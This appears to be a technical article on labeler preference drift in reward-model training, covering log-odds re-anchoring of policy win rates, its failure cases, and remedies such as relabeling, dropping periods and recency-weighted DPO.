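A project can test how much drift affects its reward model by training one model on early labels and another on late ones, then testing each on held-out labels from both periods. If both models predict the late labels about equally well, drift has probably done little damage. The two training sets need to be the same size and contain similar kinds of pairs, or those differences could explain the result.

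### Re-anchoring a comparison between policies

Drift can also distort comparisons between policies from different periods. Suppose policy A beats the reference outputs 55% of the time in period one, and policy B beats them 62% of the time in period two. If an unchanged baseline's win rate against the reference outputs also rose, from 40% to 48%, B's higher win rate may reflect drift rather than a preference for B over A.

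Re-anchoring measures each policy's lead over the baseline in the same period, using log-odds:

| | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Policy against the reference | A: ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 | B: ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 |
| Baseline against the reference | ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 | ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 |
| Policy's lead over the baseline | 0.61 | 0.57 |

A leads the baseline by 0.61 and B by 0.57, so B's apparent gain over A disappears. The same correction puts B at about 54% by the period-one standard, compared with A's 55%. A project that reports both standards could give B's result as 62% by current judgments and about 54% by the earlier ones.

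Subtracting the baseline's 8-point rise directly would also give 54% here, but only because all the rates are near 50%. For a policy that wins 90% of the time, subtracting 8 points gives 82%, while the log-odds correction gives 87%.

The correction adds noise. If each of the four rates comes from 1,000 independent labels, the uncorrected gain of 0.29 has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.47. After correction, the difference is −0.04, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.21, so B could still be better by the equivalent of about 5 points. With only 200 baseline labels in each period, the margin grows from ±0.25 to ±0.43. The correction for the scientists' repeated idea also added noise. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the AI ideas that appeared in a single survey, the gain shrank from 0.57 points to 0.12 but did not turn negative.

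### When the correction fails

Re-anchoring assumes that drift changed only how labelers value the reference outputs, and that this change affected the reference's comparisons with the baseline and both policies equally. Subtracting one log-odds from the other then cancels the reference's score. If labelers also changed how they value the policies relative to the baseline, the correction gives the wrong answer.

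For example, suppose labelers came to value completeness more, and the log-odds of preferring an output over the reference rose by 0.325 for each unit by which the output is more complete. The baseline is one unit more complete than the references, A is as complete as they are, and B is two units more complete. The table shows how all three would do against the references if labelers could judge them in both periods.

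| | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 48% |
| Policy A | 55% | 55% |
| Policy B | 46% | 62% |

The project would observe the same four rates as before, because it tested A only in period one and B only in period two. But A is clearly better by the earlier standard and B by the later one. Re-anchoring would estimate B's rate at 54% in period one and A's at 63% in period two. Both estimates would be about 8 points too high, making the policies look nearly equal by either standard.

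A second saved model offers a partial check. If the baseline's change correctly predicts how the second model's win rate moves, the assumption is more plausible, especially if that model writes similarly to the new policies. The Arena correction passed a test of this kind, but that correction concerned verdicts that both answers were bad, not choices between two answers.

If the project saved A's outputs, it can avoid the correction by asking current labelers to compare A with B directly. For two similar policies, 1,000 of these labels give a standard error of about 0.06 in log-odds. The re-anchored difference used 4,000 labels and had twice that standard error. But a direct comparison only shows which policy labelers prefer now, so the project needs people who can still apply the old standard to learn which policy was better by that standard.

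### Retraining, relabeling and dropping a period

Re-anchoring corrects an evaluation but not the individual labels, which the reward model still has to learn from. Under the assumptions that follow, the table compares five remedies for a project with 40,000 labels, half collected before the change and half after.

| Remedy | New labels | Labels lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the labelers | Practice labels only | None | Routine in exam marking, but an attempt to test feedback to raters failed |
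| Relabel the most affected pairs | 3,000 | 3,000 replaced | NAEP raters largely reproduced scores from eight years earlier |
| Drop one period | None | 20,000 | Simulated drift |
| Add period or labeler terms | None | None | Common in exam scoring; in simulated preference data, adding the date to prompts hardly helped |
| Give recent labels more weight | None | Equivalent to about 24,600 | Simulated drift |

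Retraining affects only future labels. If most of the change came from new hires, the project can retrain only them. A project that adopts the new standard should write down what the experienced labelers have learned and teach it to newcomers.

Relabeling repairs existing labels, but relabeling every pair is expensive. *StalePO* (2026) describes the same problem in machine translation, where a service that handles millions of text segments a month cannot afford new human editing for each new model. To save money, a project can relabel only the pairs on which the early and late reward models predict different winners. If the models disagree on 15% of the 20,000 pairs from one period, the project has 3,000 to relabel. Some of this disagreement comes from chance, so the project should also train two models on random halves of the early labels and measure how often those two disagree.

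The choice of standard determines which period needs relabeling. To restore the original standard, the project relabels late pairs, which contain the outputs that matter most to the project. To adopt the new standard, it relabels early pairs, many of which it can skip if current policies no longer produce similar outputs. One new label per pair is still noisy on close calls, so relabeling moves the overall preference toward the chosen standard but doesn't make every label correct.

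Dropping the labels from the unwanted period requires no new labels, but it can increase the error if the drift was small. Suppose a project wants to estimate how often labelers currently prefer one option in one kind of comparison, and the true share is near 60%. With 200 labels from each period, using only the late labels gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Pooling both periods reduces this to 2.4 points but adds a bias of half the drift. Pooling gives the smaller average squared error if the drift is less than about 4.9 points. With 20,000 labels from each period, that threshold falls to about 0.5 points, so large projects have more reason to separate the periods.

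Early preference labels could still be useful for criteria that didn't drift, and dropping the whole period would throw that information away. *StalePO* reports a similar case in translation, where old human edits are typically worse than a current model's output on most qualities but better on the few where the model is still weak. Those edits went out of date because the model improved, though, not because the editors changed.

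### Adding the period or the labeler to the reward model

A reward model can use all the labels and still allow the criteria to differ between periods. A separate constant for each period would work only for absolute judgments, since it cancels when labelers compare two outputs. For relative judgments, the period has to change the weight on some quality:

score difference = w_accuracy × (difference in accuracy) + w_length(t) × (difference in length)

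In the earlier example, the weight on accuracy stayed at 0.4 while the weight on length rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The model can estimate one accuracy weight from all the labels and a separate length weight for each period. When training the policy, the project then sets the length weight to 0.2 to follow the old standard or 0.8 to follow the new one. This method cannot correct drift in a quality that the model does not include.

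If the change came from the labeler pool, the project can give each labeler their own weights in the model or change how much each group's labels count. In the running example, continuing labelers prefer the reference 58% of the time and new ones 46%, for an average of 52%. Counting each new labeler's label a quarter as much as a continuing labeler's raises the average to 55.6%. Reweighting this way makes sense only if the project has a reason to trust the continuing labelers more, since the new labelers may be closer to what users want.

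Projects can also include the date in a large language model's input and let the model learn how preferences changed. Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt, but this made no significant difference in a test where preferences gradually shifted from one country's opinions to another's. The model had not seen the test's time step in training, which may have made the date less useful.

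### Giving recent labels more weight

Son and colleagues had more success with a change to direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that trains a policy without a separate reward model. They multiply each label's loss by:

weight = γ^(steps before the latest one)

The number γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label from 14 steps before the latest one counts about half as much as the newest, and one from 50 steps before counts about 8% as much. If each of 100 steps has the same number of labels, the weighted data give about as much precision as 39 equally weighted steps, which is why the table shows a loss of 24,600 labels.

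In the pooling example, if the preference for the chatty style fell from 60% to 40% halfway through the 100 steps, the weighted share would be 41%, compared with 50% without weights. If it fell only for the last 20 steps, the weighted share would be 47%, compared with 56%. The weights help in both cases, but a late change leaves more of the old preference in the data.

The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes the latest standard is the right one. If labelers became careless toward the end, the method would give the most weight to the worst labels.

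All the drift in the experiments was simulated. In one test of a sudden change, one reward model chose the winners in 10,000 training pairs from a public dataset up to step 51, 66 or 81, and another chose them from then on. The researchers varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed from 50% to 100%, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In this test and a similar one with 15,000 pairs, weighting improved accuracy on the new preferences by as much as 20% over ordinary DPO when disagreement was high and the change came late. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

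This makes it doubtful that weighting would help much with drift of a more ordinary size. A fall in the reference win rate from 60% to 52% could mean that as few as 8% of the choices changed. But weighting didn't reduce accuracy when the training data had no drift, so the risk may be small.

Other tests used gradual changes. In one, with 15,000 training pairs, the preferences moved from helpfulness to safety over about a third of the steps, and weighting beat ordinary DPO by more than 10%. In the test with countries' opinions, weighting reached an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55%. The researchers also tried a sliding window, which drops labels older than a fixed number of steps. In a small artificial problem, the window eventually did about as well as weighting but needed more training, even with the best window length.

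Choosing γ is harder in a real project because the date of the change has to be estimated, perhaps from the project's CUSUM chart. For the data on helpfulness and safety, the researchers knew the date because they had introduced the change themselves, and they calculated γ from it. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. γ may not need to be exact, since the final accuracy in the artificial problem was similar for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

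The paper also proves an upper bound on the method's error, in a simplified setting with a known limit on the total drift. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. For standard methods without drift, the corresponding bounds shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving them takes four times as many.

### Real changes and newer training methods

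For each person, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on actual choices from one session and tested it on choices from later ones. Among the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, three of four tests showed errors increasing with the number of choices made since training. Ordinary inconsistency would make these people hard to predict at any time, so the increase suggests that some of them also changed their criteria.

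The models trained on individuals had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. A GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together did worse than the individual models for every group. This gives some support for modeling labelers separately, but GPT-2 is a different kind of model and was trained on a smaller share of each person's choices. The individual models also had an easier task than most reward models, since each patient was described by only eight characteristics.

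The study did not test recency weights, but it suggests them for legitimate changes in preference and suggests methods that tolerate noisy labels for random changes. Its data would be useful for testing recency weights on real changes, because each person made at least 180 choices in a known order.

More recent methods are also designed to preserve what a model learned earlier. *LifeAlign* (2025) trains a model on new preferences while protecting its previous behavior. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general approach as minimizing the sum of a loss on current preferences and a penalty for moving away from earlier models or preferences. Setting the size of the penalty is partly a choice between the old and new labeling standards, since a larger penalty keeps more of the old behavior. If the early labelers rewarded invented facts, a large penalty would preserve that mistake.

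*ATLAS* (2026) suggests updating the reference policy, which is the model that DPO keeps the trained policy close to and is unrelated to reference outputs. In the paper's mathematical analysis, keeping this model fixed can cause errors to accumulate steadily under drift, while regular updates can slow the accumulation. The analysis uses a simplified problem with a limited set of possible answers, and the authors caution that it doesn't capture the full training of a language model.

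The time scale matters when a project borrows such a method. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds time-based weights to DPO, but for conversations where the user's intentions change between turns. Its weights depend on a turn's position in the conversation, so a March label and a September label from the same turn would get the same weight.
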